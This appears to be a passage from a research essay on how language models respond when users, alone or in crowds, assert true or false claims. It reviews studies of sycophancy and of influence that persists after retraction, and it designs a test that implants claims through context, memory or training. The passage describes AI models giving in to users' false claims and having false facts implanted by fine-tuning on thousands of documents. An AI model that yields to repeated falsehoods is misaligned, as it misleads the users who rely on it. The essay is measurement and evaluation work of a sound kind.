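leftover influence = probability of the false answer after the repair − its probability in a clean conversation.

In Mistral-7B, this was still 0.66 on one set of hard questions after the user asked the model to ignore the earlier messages. Across 14 pairings of a model with a set of questions, a retraction by the user, a stronger instruction or a request to check the answer fully restored the original behavior in only two or three. Deleting the conversation worked in all 14, as expected, because the model then reads almost the same text as in the clean conversation. If the claim came through the context window, a fresh session therefore mainly checks that nothing has leaked. It is a more informative test when memory or training could have carried the claim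 over.

Restarting the conversation also discards good corrections. Dutta and colleagues tried asking the question again in a new conversation whenever a model had reversed its answer. This reduced persisting falsehoods from 2 in 200 to none, but on a separate set of genuine corrections it reduced right answers from 163 in 200 to none. A recovery test therefore needs to include both falsehoods and genuine corrections.

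### A test for many users

None of these tests directly measures how a model responds when a crowd repeats a claim. A test that did could vary five things.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | True, false |
| Model's starting probability | 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20, 1 in 2 |
| Number of assertions | 1, 3, 10, 100, 1,000 |
| Where they come from | One user repeating it, users who copied one post, independent users |
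| How they reach the model | Context window, memory, training |

The test should pair each true claim with a false one that the model finds equally plausible. For example, it could pair real events after the knowledge cutoff, such as Maduro's capture, with similar events that never happened. Messages should be worded the same whatever their source, so that only the record of where they came from changes. One version of the test should give the model that record, to show whether the model can use it. Another should leave the model to infer from clues where the messages came from, as it usually would with real users.

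It is hard to measure the starting probability by asking the same question repeatedly. Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times, and note that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a model that would give the other answer up to 13% of the time. Ruling out anything above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 identical answers. For strong beliefs, a tester has to read the answer probabilities directly or, if the developer doesn't provide them, ask the model for its odds.

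Three controls separate the effect of the crowd from other effects. The first is a plain re-ask, which repeats the question without any claim. In some of Huang and Zhang's arithmetic conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers with no pushback. The second is a length control, which replaces the crowd's messages with the same number of messages that take no position. In Qu and colleagues' study, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure. The third is Hu and Qu's speaker-free control, which presents the same assertions without attributing them to anyone.

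Small differences in wording can also change the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark on which models gave in more often to objections made before they answered than to those made afterwards. Among SycEval's milder objections, only the early ones named an alternative answer. Naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 points. When both early and late objections named an answer, models gave in more often to the late ones in three of five tests.

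Huang and Zhang found that the models most swayed by a user's opinion weren't generally those most swayed by a bare challenge. GPT-5-mini shifted by 38.1 points after an opinion and only 4.7 after a mild challenge. A many-user test should therefore state the claim in every message and use several wordings.

After each exposure, the tester would record the model's stated answer, the probability it gives the claim, what it does in a task that depends on the claim, and its answer in a fresh session. The tester would then supply a genuine correction and check whether the model accepts it.

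The context version is easy to run because a thousand short messages fit into a large context window. In the memory version, each assertion goes into a shared store before a new session begins. The training version takes the most compute, but one run can cover many conditions if each condition gets its own claims. There are 78 combinations of truth, starting probability, number and source, because the three kinds of source are identical when there is only one assertion. With 20 claims in each, the run would need about 400,000 short texts. The tester should repeat it with the claims reassigned, in case some are easier to implant. A flat result wouldn't prove good judgment, because the model may have seen too few texts about each claim. Slocum and colleagues usually needed at least 2,000 documents to implant one fact in a large model.

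### The curves to expect

To calculate the right answers, the tester has to specify how people come to make the claim. Suppose everyone asked would assert it if it were true, and one person in three would assert it by mistake if it were false. Each independent assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Copies of one post, shared without checking, count together as one assertion, and so do one person's repetitions. The table shows the probability that each of four idealized models would assign to a claim that started at 1 in 1,000.

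| Model | Source of the assertions | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | One user or copies | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Calibrated | Independent users | 0.3% | 2.6% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Repetition-driven | Any | 0.3% | 2.6% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Copy-blind | One user | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Copy-blind | Copies or independent users | 0.3% | 2.6% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
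| Stubborn | Any | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With independent users only, the calibrated, repetition-driven and copy-blind models look identical. With one persistent user, the calibrated and copy-blind models look identical, and the stubborn model looks almost the same. Only the copied assertions distinguish the calibrated model from the copy-blind one. Real models will probably fall between these types, so the useful result is how much of the independent-user effect remains when the assertions come from copies or one user.

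Changing the starting probability gives another check. If the claim starts at 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, a calibrated model should pass even odds after three independent assertions instead of seven. A model that discards part of its initial view, as the models Kawada and Kellis tested did, would pass even odds too early.

The scoring has to allow for independent people happening to make the same mistake. Ten of them would all make the same mistake about a false claim only once in 59,049 tries, but if the test includes that case, a calibrated model will accept the falsehood, and an evidence-based score should count this as correct. The tester can score the difference between the actual and warranted change in log-odds, but should report drift and stubbornness separately so that they don't cancel out. The scale needs a cap at the highest counts, because a thousand independent assertions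 would warrant a change of about 1,099 in log-odds, far more than any model could express.

### What existing tests already cover

Researchers have tried most of these parts separately. Qu and colleagues, and Hussain and Nielbo, compared true and false claims with at most six peers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested up to ten participants and found that, for words the models used on their own, one participant had nearly half the effect of ten. The effect levelled off after five participants, but their results don't show whether it would stay level up to a thousand.

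Shao et al. and Huang, Liu et al. calculated exact answers for dependent reports. Other teams have measured memory, retraining and actions, usually one at a time. *BeliefShift* has only one user in each trajectory, which its paper lists as a limitation, and the two recovery studies also used a single user.

Metales and colleagues came closest to the full test, because they used true and false claims, varied the number of copies and followed the claims into a model's training. But the reports they used came from news outlets, and they used about ten copies at most. No study seems to have combined all parts of the test, or to have compared a thousand copied assertions with a thousand independent ones.
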